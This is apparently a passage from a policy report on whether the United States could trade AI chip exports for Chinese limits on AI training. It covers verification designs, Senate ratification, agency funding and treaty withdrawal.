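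Once the sixth and last shipment arrives, China gains nothing more by complying, and American officials can foresee this when they sign. An agreement with no last shipment would avoid the problem. Chips go out of date quickly, so Washington could offer a better one each year, as long as American chips are better than Chinese ones.

Under a second design, exporters would sell chips with built-in checks. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 200 kilometres away. This would expose smuggling, but it would not show what the chip was computing.

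Belfield described stronger controls. A chip could be designed to slow down or stop unless another party kept renewing a signed certificate, or a training run could require every party's approval before it started. With such controls, the United States could block the use of chips it had already delivered. China would see them as a way for American officials to shut down part of its AI industry during a dispute over Taiwan. Its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about such a possibility in 2025. A fairer version would give China the same power over chips in the United States, but no American administration is likely to accept that.

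The third design keeps the chips out of China. A Chinese company might rent 20,000 of them in Malaysia, where the operator would record the size of every training run and auditors would check the records. The November rule gives Washington a legal basis for this, since the bureau can attach conditions to the licences it now requires.

Beijing might find this design the easiest to tolerate, because Chinese officials apparently mind American chips much less when they are abroad. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States was understood to have licensed up to 100,000 H200s for each approved company, but that most of the chips must stay outside mainland China.

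| Design | What each side gives | What each can take back | How each could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments in stages | US: chips. China: access for inspectors | US: later shipments. China: later inspections | US: delay a shipment on a pretext. China: train in secret on other chips |
| Chips with built-in checks | US: chips. China: information about where they are, and perhaps how it uses them | US: the use of the chips, if they have a switch. China: its cooperation | US: hide extra functions in the chips. China: tamper with them |
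| Supervised data centers abroad | US: rented computing power. China: records of its companies' training runs | US: all access, at once. China: its companies' business | US: copy models or data. China: rent through front companies, or finish the training at home |

The second and third designs would monitor only American chips. To verify a cap on everything China trains, inspectors would also need to see data centers full of Huawei's chips, such as the one at Horinger.

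### The case for offering chips

China is short of chips, as the leaders of its AI companies have admitted, so an offer to ease export controls would address a need.

The United States can't bargain with export controls if China expects them to tighten whatever it does. Belfield argued that his proposed agreement was less hostile to China than existing policy because it "at least provides a path for loosening" the restrictions once China has given verifiable assurances. Salib put more weight on pressure and thought Washington had to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. Both approaches require the United States to say what China could do to get better treatment, which it has not done.

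One argument for acting soon is that if Huawei catches up with Nvidia, permission to buy American chips will be worth little to China, and Washington will have lost the chance to trade that permission for something.

### What the sale would do to the American lead

The controls exist to keep China behind, so relaxing them would narrow the American lead. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. If it sold China enough chips to double China's compute, the ratio would fall to about 4.5 to 1.

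A cap on training would only partly reduce the damage, because Chinese companies could still use the new chips to run more AI workers. The ability to run more AI workers than China is the American advantage that Parrack and RAND valued most, and Washington would be giving up some of it in exchange for a limit on training. The trade might still benefit Washington if it feared an accident in a Chinese laboratory or secret Chinese progress more than it feared Chinese competition.

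The United States would give up less by selling chips to supervised data centers, because it could end access at any time. But Chinese companies would keep any models they had already trained there.

### How long China will need American chips

In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) called export controls "a policy of the past". He argued that China's leaders don't want their AI industry to depend on American chips, because the United States could exploit that dependence at any time. On his account, they know Huawei's chips are worse for training but accept the gap for now, and the controls only help them persuade Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

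Huawei is still a long way from replacing Nvidia. Jeffrey Kessler, an American official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, which together would have the computing power of about 450,000 Nvidia H100s.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that Chinese chips are good enough to run AI models but perhaps not yet to train them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had failed to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. In December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said that the newer Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. Running a model is easier than training one, so this progress doesn't prove that China can train a frontier model without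 American hardware.

The best evidence that China would rather go short of chips is a stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong. About 600,000 were in storage there in November 2026 because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, Reuters reported in an article that AsiaOne carried. An H200 does the same number of operations per second as an H100, so those idle chips had more than seven times the computing power that Cottier and Bye estimated for Horinger. They also outnumbered the 910Cs that Huawei planned to make in the whole year.

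A government that leaves so much computing power in storage is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors in exchange for more. Beijing may, however, be holding out for better terms or rationing imports so that Huawei keeps its customers. Several large internet companies did receive about 10,000 chips each.

China would probably value the means to make its own chips more than it would value finished chips. In August 2025, according to the Financial Times, it asked Washington to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need and that Chinese companies struggle to produce. Better chip-making machines would help it even more. But after a few years with those goods, China would no longer depend on American suppliers, and Washington would have nothing left to withhold if China broke the agreement. Finished chips are therefore the safest thing the United States can offer.

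### Concessions that Washington can revoke

H20 sales to China were banned and then allowed again within four months. The H200 was available under the new licensing policy for less than a year before Nvidia stopped shipping it. A Chinese official who agreed to inspections in exchange for chips could reasonably expect the chips to stop coming, and China could not take back what the inspectors had already learned.

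Disagreements within the American government add to the doubt. The administration was divided in November over how to regulate chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander noted that members of Congress were seeking a law setting tough limits on chip sales to China. Such a law could override a president's promise.

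In September, Xiao had asked both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington issued its rule three days before the summit. That looked like bad faith to anyone who shared Xiao's view, although The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) noted that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before such meetings. The commerce department was also under pressure over reports that it had ignored Nvidia chip smuggling.

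Washington could make an offer of chips more credible by giving up some control over them. It might ship the chips to a third country, where an AI agency would release them whenever inspectors reported that China had complied. A new president could cancel future shipments but could not take back chips already held there.

### Whether officials would trade a security measure

Before the Geneva talks, Biden's officials said the chip export controls were not up for negotiation. If American governments really treat the controls as a security measure they won't bargain away, they can't offer to loosen them in return for Chinese participation.

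The Trump administration has traded export controls for Chinese concessions. In May 2025 it restricted sales of chip design software to China, and in July it lifted the restriction as part of a truce in which China allowed more rare earth exports. That month Treasury Secretary Bessent called Nvidia's H20 a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in trade talks, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the resumption of H20 sales was part of the deal on rare-earth magnets.

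A few months later it happened again. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. China answered in October with much wider controls on rare earths. In November each side suspended its new measure for a year.

So the administration will trade export controls, but it has traded them only for minerals and money, never for a limit on AI. The H20 and the H200 were older or weaker than Nvidia's best chips, which Trump kept off the Chinese market. The sales are good evidence that he would offer China a second-best chip for something he wanted. It is less clear that he would trade chips for limits on Chinese AI that came with inspectors, since he rejects limits on American AI and wants to keep the lead.

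American politics has also moved against chip sales to China. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for them as Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November over a personal scandal. MacCarthy thought the scandal had allowed both parties to return to their shared support for tighter controls on Chinese AI companies.

### China's counter-leverage

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals, including two used in strong magnets for electric cars and missiles. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week in May because it had run out of magnets.

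The October 2025 controls added five more metals and covered products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign chips. China also said it would review exports for making the most advanced chips case by case. It paused these measures that November, and a year later extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. A similar pause on restrictions on gallium, germanium and other materials runs until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The April 2025 licence requirements are still in force.

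This makes it harder for the United States to trade chips for inspections, because China can offer minerals instead. It can let a shipment of magnets go this month and hold up the next one, with little harm to its security. Accepting inspections would be a much bigger concession, and China could never fully take it back. Each time Washington relaxes a control to get minerals, it has less to offer for anything else.

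American factories' need for Chinese metals also limits the threat that Salib wanted to use. According to Hindustan Times, officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response to the November rule. Both countries' leverage may weaken in time. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and China is building up Huawei. If both efforts succeed, neither country will have much to offer the other in such a deal, or much to threaten it with.

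### Whether either government has proposed the exchange

There is no public evidence that either government has offered to trade chips for limits on AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip controls were outside the discussion when Bessent proposed the incident channel in September 2026. China's known requests for relief from chip controls were part of trade talks. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders discussed guardrails for AI in Shenzhen and made no breakthrough on chips or rare earths.

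Some American experts want export controls kept out of the AI talks with China. MacCarthy and Schonander, who wanted looser controls, wrote that the United States "should not even be contemplating" allowing China more powerful chips in return for constraints on its open-source models. Chris McGuire, who wanted tighter controls, agreed that the talks should not cover them. Keeping export controls out protects the talks from a trade dispute but leaves American negotiators with little to offer.

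The same American officials handle both the AI dialogue and chip export controls. Bessent has led the preparations for the dialogue, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and ordered the November chip rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent could link the two quickly if Trump wanted him to.

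### What the controls could buy

The United States does not need to make concessions on chips to get China to talk. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel without any published concession on chips, and Xi discussed AI with Trump in Shenzhen three days after the new rule. A temporary freeze on new restrictions might make the talks more candid, as Xiao suggested, and the United States would give up very little.

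The United States could realistically trade chip access for a testing standard. The bureau could license a data center in Malaysia to serve a Chinese company on condition that the company tested whether any large model it trained there could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Because this would be a business contract, Beijing would not have to sign a treaty or admit anyone to its territory. But Beijing could forbid Chinese companies to accept the condition, and the companies could avoid the tests by training in China. The standard would also bind only Chinese customers unless American companies had to run the same tests.

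In exchange for looser controls, China might accept inspections of supervised data centers abroad, and perhaps checks on where exported chips are. These would give an agency some experience and a partial record of Chinese AI training. Researchers, including joint Chinese and Western teams, are studying methods for more extensive checks; *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is one example.

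China would want far more than finished chips in return for letting inspectors into its whole frontier program. It would probably ask for memory and chip-making machines, which Washington has the best reasons to refuse, and for inspectors in American data centers on the same terms. If the two governments ever agreed to inspect each other, an offer of chips could compensate China for accepting a limit while it was behind, but the United States would still have to accept inspection itself.

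## Whether the money, the ratification and the promises would last

If the American and Chinese presidents signed a treaty creating an AI agency, the US Constitution would still require two-thirds of the senators present to approve it, which means 67 votes when all 100 attend. Congress would also have to pass laws that bind American companies and fund the agency every year. China could approve a treaty much faster, but outsiders would find it hard to make the Chinese government keep its promises.

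### Sixty-seven senators

The Senate has approved arms control treaties easily when the leaders of both parties supported them. It approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, passed by only 71 to 26 in 2010, and President Barack Obama first had to promise about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and plants that maintain American warheads. Senators who doubted an AI treaty might ask for a similar promise, such as more money for military AI, which would worry China.

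The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows what happens without such support. It bans all nuclear explosions. Countries had set off more than 2,000 of them before the treaty, over half of them American (Kimball, 2026, *The CTBT at 30*). Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign, in September 1996. Jesse Helms, chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee, then held the treaty back for two years. When Democrats demanded a vote, the Republican leadership scheduled one at about two weeks' notice, and on 13 October 1999 the treaty got 48 votes, 19 short of what it needed. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests and that American warheads would stay reliable without testing.

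The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the vote did not lead to new tests. But it did keep inspectors out, because the treaty allows inspections at suspected test sites only once it takes effect. That requires ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States and China. China signed on the same day as Clinton and has not ratified the treaty either. China would have little reason to ratify an AI treaty before the Senate did.

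### What a president can promise alone

A president who can't find 67 votes has two other routes. Congress can approve an agreement by a simple majority in each house, as it did for the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. Or the president can make an executive agreement on his own authority. A 1961 arms control law limits this second route by requiring a treaty or an act of Congress for any obligation to limit the country's armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers would argue about whether a cap on training AI models falls under that rule.

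Executive agreements are quick to make and easy to leave. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Donald Trump took it out in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. Obama's nuclear deal with Iran, which he also did not submit as a treaty, lasted less than three years before Trump abandoned it. The Senate did approve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and each lasted about 30 years before the United States withdrew.

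An executive agreement would also give a president little power over the companies it was meant to limit. When the Commerce Department barred two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it relied on export law, which Congress had not written for AI models running on American servers. One of Anthropic's customers sued within two weeks, as Rasser (2026) recounted in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The government soon lifted the restriction, but a company facing a permanent cap on training would have strong reason to sue. Rasser wanted Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers. An international agency would need a law of this kind in place before it could rely on American promises.

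Officials change too. The Geneva talks of 2024 ended when the administration that had started them left office. In April 2026, according to Asia Society, the White House pushed out the new head of the American testing center after four days in the job because he had worked for Anthropic.

### Companies, Congress and voters after the midterms

Neither party has close to 67 senators after the November 2026 midterms, so an AI treaty would need many votes from both. Trump, who rejects global governance of AI, remains president until January 2029.

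The companies have funded opposing sides on regulation. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a campaign group that had more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The leading laboratories have since moved closer to agreement on testing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that by July the White House was reviewing a plan, which Scott Bessent helped develop, for an industry-funded body like the one Demis Hassabis had proposed. That body would be American, so the companies' support for it doesn't show that they would welcome foreign inspectors.

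Congress is less hostile to AI regulation than one might expect from Trump's speeches. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure from a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to require developers to submit the most advanced models to the Energy Department for testing. But many of the same legislators want tighter limits on chip sales to China, and none of them has yet had to vote on an agreement that would bind both countries.

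The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Finke thought public support for limits was plausible in the United States and Britain. But this general concern might not survive a campaign against a particular treaty, especially if opponents said it would let Chinese officials into American data centers.

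### Who can commit China

China's legislature would be a much smaller obstacle. Its standing committee took less than four months after the signing in Shanghai to ratify the agreement that created WAICO, and it doesn't reject treaties that the Communist Party's leaders want. The difficulty is getting the leaders to want a treaty and then making the rest of the state carry it out.

According to Asia Society, China's diplomats could not direct the bodies that manage Chinese AI, because the foreign ministry does not have the rank, budget or technical staff. The commerce ministry has more influence through its export controls, but more powerful bodies can overrule it.

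| Body | What it does about AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Registers AI services for the public and requires security assessments |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Planning, data centers and chip supply |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Cybercrime, network security and intelligence |
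| People's Liberation Army | Military AI, through its own chain of command |

Xi Jinping alone heads China's Communist Party, state and armed forces. Asia Society thought the officials to watch were those who shape what he hears about AI. They include two whom an American negotiator might never meet: Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who also sits on the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees technology policy.

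China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. The association is a network of universities and research centers that mainly represents China abroad, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*. Several members test models, though the quality of their work is sometimes unclear. The association could supply experts for an agency, but it has no power over Chinese laboratories.

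A promise from Xi might outlast several American presidents, because he has led China since 2012 and faces no term limit. But it would depend heavily on his continued support, because China has no independent court or opposition party that could force the government to comply. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled, under a treaty China had ratified, against China's claims in the South China Sea. Beijing called the ruling null and void but stayed in the treaty. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear weapons talks with Washington because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It could likewise postpone an AI agency's inspections during an unrelated dispute, without formally withdrawing from the agency.

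### What an agency would cost

The money is a minor matter. The International Atomic Energy Agency proposed to collect about €439 million from its members for 2026 (*Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget*, 2025). Only €172 million of that would pay for safeguards. The chemical weapons inspectorate has a smaller budget of €82.9 million for 2026, which covers 210 inspections of industrial sites (OPCW, 2025).

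Both organisations divide their costs among members using an adjusted version of the UN's scale. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) puts the American share at 22 per cent and the Chinese share at 20.004 per cent for 2025 to 2027. The scale is based mainly on national income, but no country pays more than 22 per cent, a cap that at present lowers only the American share. The IAEA's top rate is still 25 per cent. The chemical weapons shares in the table come from the OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025).

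| | Members' dues for 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspectorate | €80 million | €17.6 million | €16.2 million |
| IAEA | €439 million | About €110 million | About €84 million |
| AI agency as large as the IAEA, on the UN scale | €439 million | €97 million | €88 million |
| AI agency ten times as large, on the UN scale | €4.4 billion | €966 million | €878 million |

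An AI agency might need to be larger than the IAEA, since it would have to buy compute and compete with AI companies for engineers, but its dues would still be small beside what those companies spend. Alphabet alone spent about $91 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly on servers and data centers, or roughly $250 million a day. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of the IAEA's annual dues in about two days, and those of the agency in the last row in about three weeks.

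### Dues that arrive late

The United States and China could most easily pay for these agencies, but they often pay late. Together they are responsible for 45 per cent of the IAEA's budget, and both have increasingly failed to pay on time, according to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 column by two former officials in nuclear diplomacy and safeguards. In June the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August. More than half the members had not yet paid for the year, including some of the largest contributors, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

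Grossi had given a similar warning in 2023. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reported that he told members they could not go on claiming to support the agency "when we don't pay for its activity".

Part of the American delay is routine. Dues are payable in January, but the American budget year starts in October, and Washington has for decades paid many of its dues late in the year. This timing doesn't explain its debts from earlier years. By the end of August 2026, the United States had paid the UN's food agency nothing for 2026 and still owed about $90 million and €58 million from earlier years, while China had paid most of its share, according to the FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). The United States paid the UN itself nothing in 2025. Early in 2026 it paid about $160 million of the nearly $4 billion it owed, according to Arab News'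 *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes*. China owed the UN about $455 million that summer, GZERO Media's *The UN’s major donor syndrome* reported.

Congress and the White House can each stop US funding. For the 2026 budget, the administration requested nothing for UN peacekeeping. Congress agreed on $1.23 billion, the same as the year before, according to USGLC's *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending*. But a vote in Congress doesn't guarantee payment. In August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign spending so late in the budget year that the money would expire before Congress had to decide. The Supreme Court let him withhold about $4 billion of it.

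Older laws can also end an agency's funding without any decision by the current government. Two American laws from the 1990s forbid payments to UN bodies that admit Palestine as a full member. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, did so in 2011, the Obama administration had to stop paying its contributions, which made up 22 per cent of the agency's budget. An AI agency within the UN system could lose its American funding if it admitted Palestine too.

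A government can put pressure on an agency by paying late, without openly opposing it. IAEA members lose their vote only after falling more than two years behind, so a government can hold back a year's dues while it waits for an inspection report, and then pay. The APLN column called the delays "bullying behaviour". The chemical weapons inspectorate aims to keep a reserve of €8 million to €9 million. If the United States and China both withheld their dues for a year, a reserve of that size would cover about a quarter of the missing money.

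Governments could protect an AI agency's funding by paying in advance. An endowment of about €11 billion earning 4 per cent a year would produce as much as the IAEA's annual dues. Under the UN's scale of assessments, the United States would make a one-time payment of €2.4 billion and China one of €2.2 billion, and neither could withhold the income later. However, Congress rarely gives up its yearly control over spending and would be reluctant to do so for a body that inspected American companies.

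A fee on AI chips or large training runs would also avoid the yearly vote. A 0.5 per cent fee on $100 billion of chip sales would raise $500 million. The Council on Foreign Relations article warned that an overseer paid by the companies it judges could lose the public's trust, as credit-rating agencies did in 2008. It proposed that the industry pay only for shared testing equipment and have no influence over the money used to write the standards.

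### How the United States has left agreements

A president could take the United States out of the agency's treaty alone, even though joining it would require the consent of 67 senators. The Constitution has no rule for leaving a treaty. In practice presidents have withdrawn on their own, and when members of Congress sued over the withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a court dismissed the case.

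George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 and left that treaty in June 2002, because it prohibited the defences he wanted to build against missiles from countries such as North Korea. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. That ended the best chance in decades to reverse the decision to deploy multiple warheads, which Kissinger later regretted.

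Trump withdrew the United States from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019. The main reason he gave was that Russia had tested and deployed a banned missile, an accusation the United States had first made publicly in 2014. His officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build hundreds of such missiles. The United States tested a land-based missile with a range the treaty had banned 16 days after the treaty ended.

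New START expired in February 2026. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump said he would rather have a new and better treaty. A month later the State Department's senior arms control official, DiNanno (2026), told the Senate that China had used the years of limits on the United States and Russia to expand its own arsenal at an unprecedented pace.

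In each case, American officials pointed to a country outside the agreement. An AI agreement between only the United States and China could face the same complaint once a third country built large data centers.

Trump has left international organisations even more readily than treaties. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026 owing it about $260 million, although the law under which it had joined required it to pay before leaving. That month Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies, including the UN's climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. The IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate were not on the list, so he evidently sees more use in agencies that inspect other countries' weapons. But even these may not get all their money. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described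 funding limits on two leading nonproliferation agencies that the State Department considered important to American security.

Congress could make it harder for a president to withdraw from an AI treaty by requiring the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, as it did for NATO in 2023. No court has ruled on whether such a law is constitutional.

### Deciding in advance when a limit ends

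Countries may leave an agreement because they no longer see its purpose. Finke examined eight treaties or groups of treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified when it would have achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly described how a dissatisfied member could withdraw. He thought a limit on AI needed both an end point and a way to withdraw, because few people want to restrict the technology forever.

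He considered several tests for when to relax a limit. The two countries could wait until experts agreed that researchers knew how to control advanced AI, but a government might not accept the experts' judgment. They could wait for a period without accidents, but accidents might be rare only because the limit was working, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. They could also set a fixed date, which is easy to check but doesn't show whether relaxing the limit would be safe.

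Finke therefore recommended postponing the choice. The limit would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

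A five-year term would be easier to sign than a permanent one, and two governments that disagree about the danger today could still accept it. But when the term ends, a government that wants to start racing again only has to reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Finke himself noted that developers who expected a time limit to lapse would spend the last years preparing for that. The agreement would be more durable if the limit continued until both governments voted to lift it, but a leader who feared being trapped would object to that condition.

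### Making it expensive to leave

A longer notice period is the simplest deterrent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the battleships of five powers, required a country to give two years' notice before leaving. This didn't stop Japan, which gave notice in December 1934, but its rivals had until the end of 1936 to plan for the end of the limits. The four months' notice Finke proposes is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 agreements he cites, though he would include no withdrawal clause if every country with a realistic chance of developing frontier AI had joined.

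Staged obligations, such as chips delivered in instalments, give each side something to lose. Steps that take time to reverse also help. The United States had destroyed its intermediate-range missiles by 1991. It tested a new one within weeks of leaving the treaty that banned them, but did not deploy a launcher for such missiles overseas until April 2024. Nobody can destroy the knowledge of how to train a model, but a company that had wired its chips to run models for customers, with slow links between small groups of chips, would need time to rebuild the data center for a large training run.

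Shared control is the strongest deterrent to leaving. In one version, which Finke mentions but does not assume, the members hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. In a milder version, each country would deposit some of its chips in a neutral country under the agency's control and forfeit them to the other if it left. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute, China has one, and each deposits a tenth of its chips. If the United States left, it would have 8.1 units and China would have 1.9, reducing the American lead from 9 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1. If China left, it would lose a tenth of its chips, and the American total would rise by about 1 per cent.

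| Device | Effect on a country that wants to leave | Would a sceptical leader sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Four months' notice | Rivals get a short warning | Yes |
| Five-year term | It can wait for the end | Yes |
| Staged obligations | It loses later benefits | Probably, if the early steps are small |
| Two years' notice | It must stand still while others prepare | Only if it feared a disaster more than losing time |
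| Chips deposited abroad | Its rival gains them | Perhaps a small number |
| Keys to each other's data centers | Its rival can shut it down | No |

A president who expects to win would accept the first three terms because he could back out with little consequence if he changed his mind. Those terms would also reassure China least, since its main fear would be that the United States would leave once it was stronger. Xi would want leaving to do the United States serious harm, but he would be very unlikely to give Washington the power to shut down Chinese data centers in return. The two might settle on a notice period that began at four months and grew by a few months with each year of compliance. Each could then leave on short notice in the early years, when it trusted the other least.
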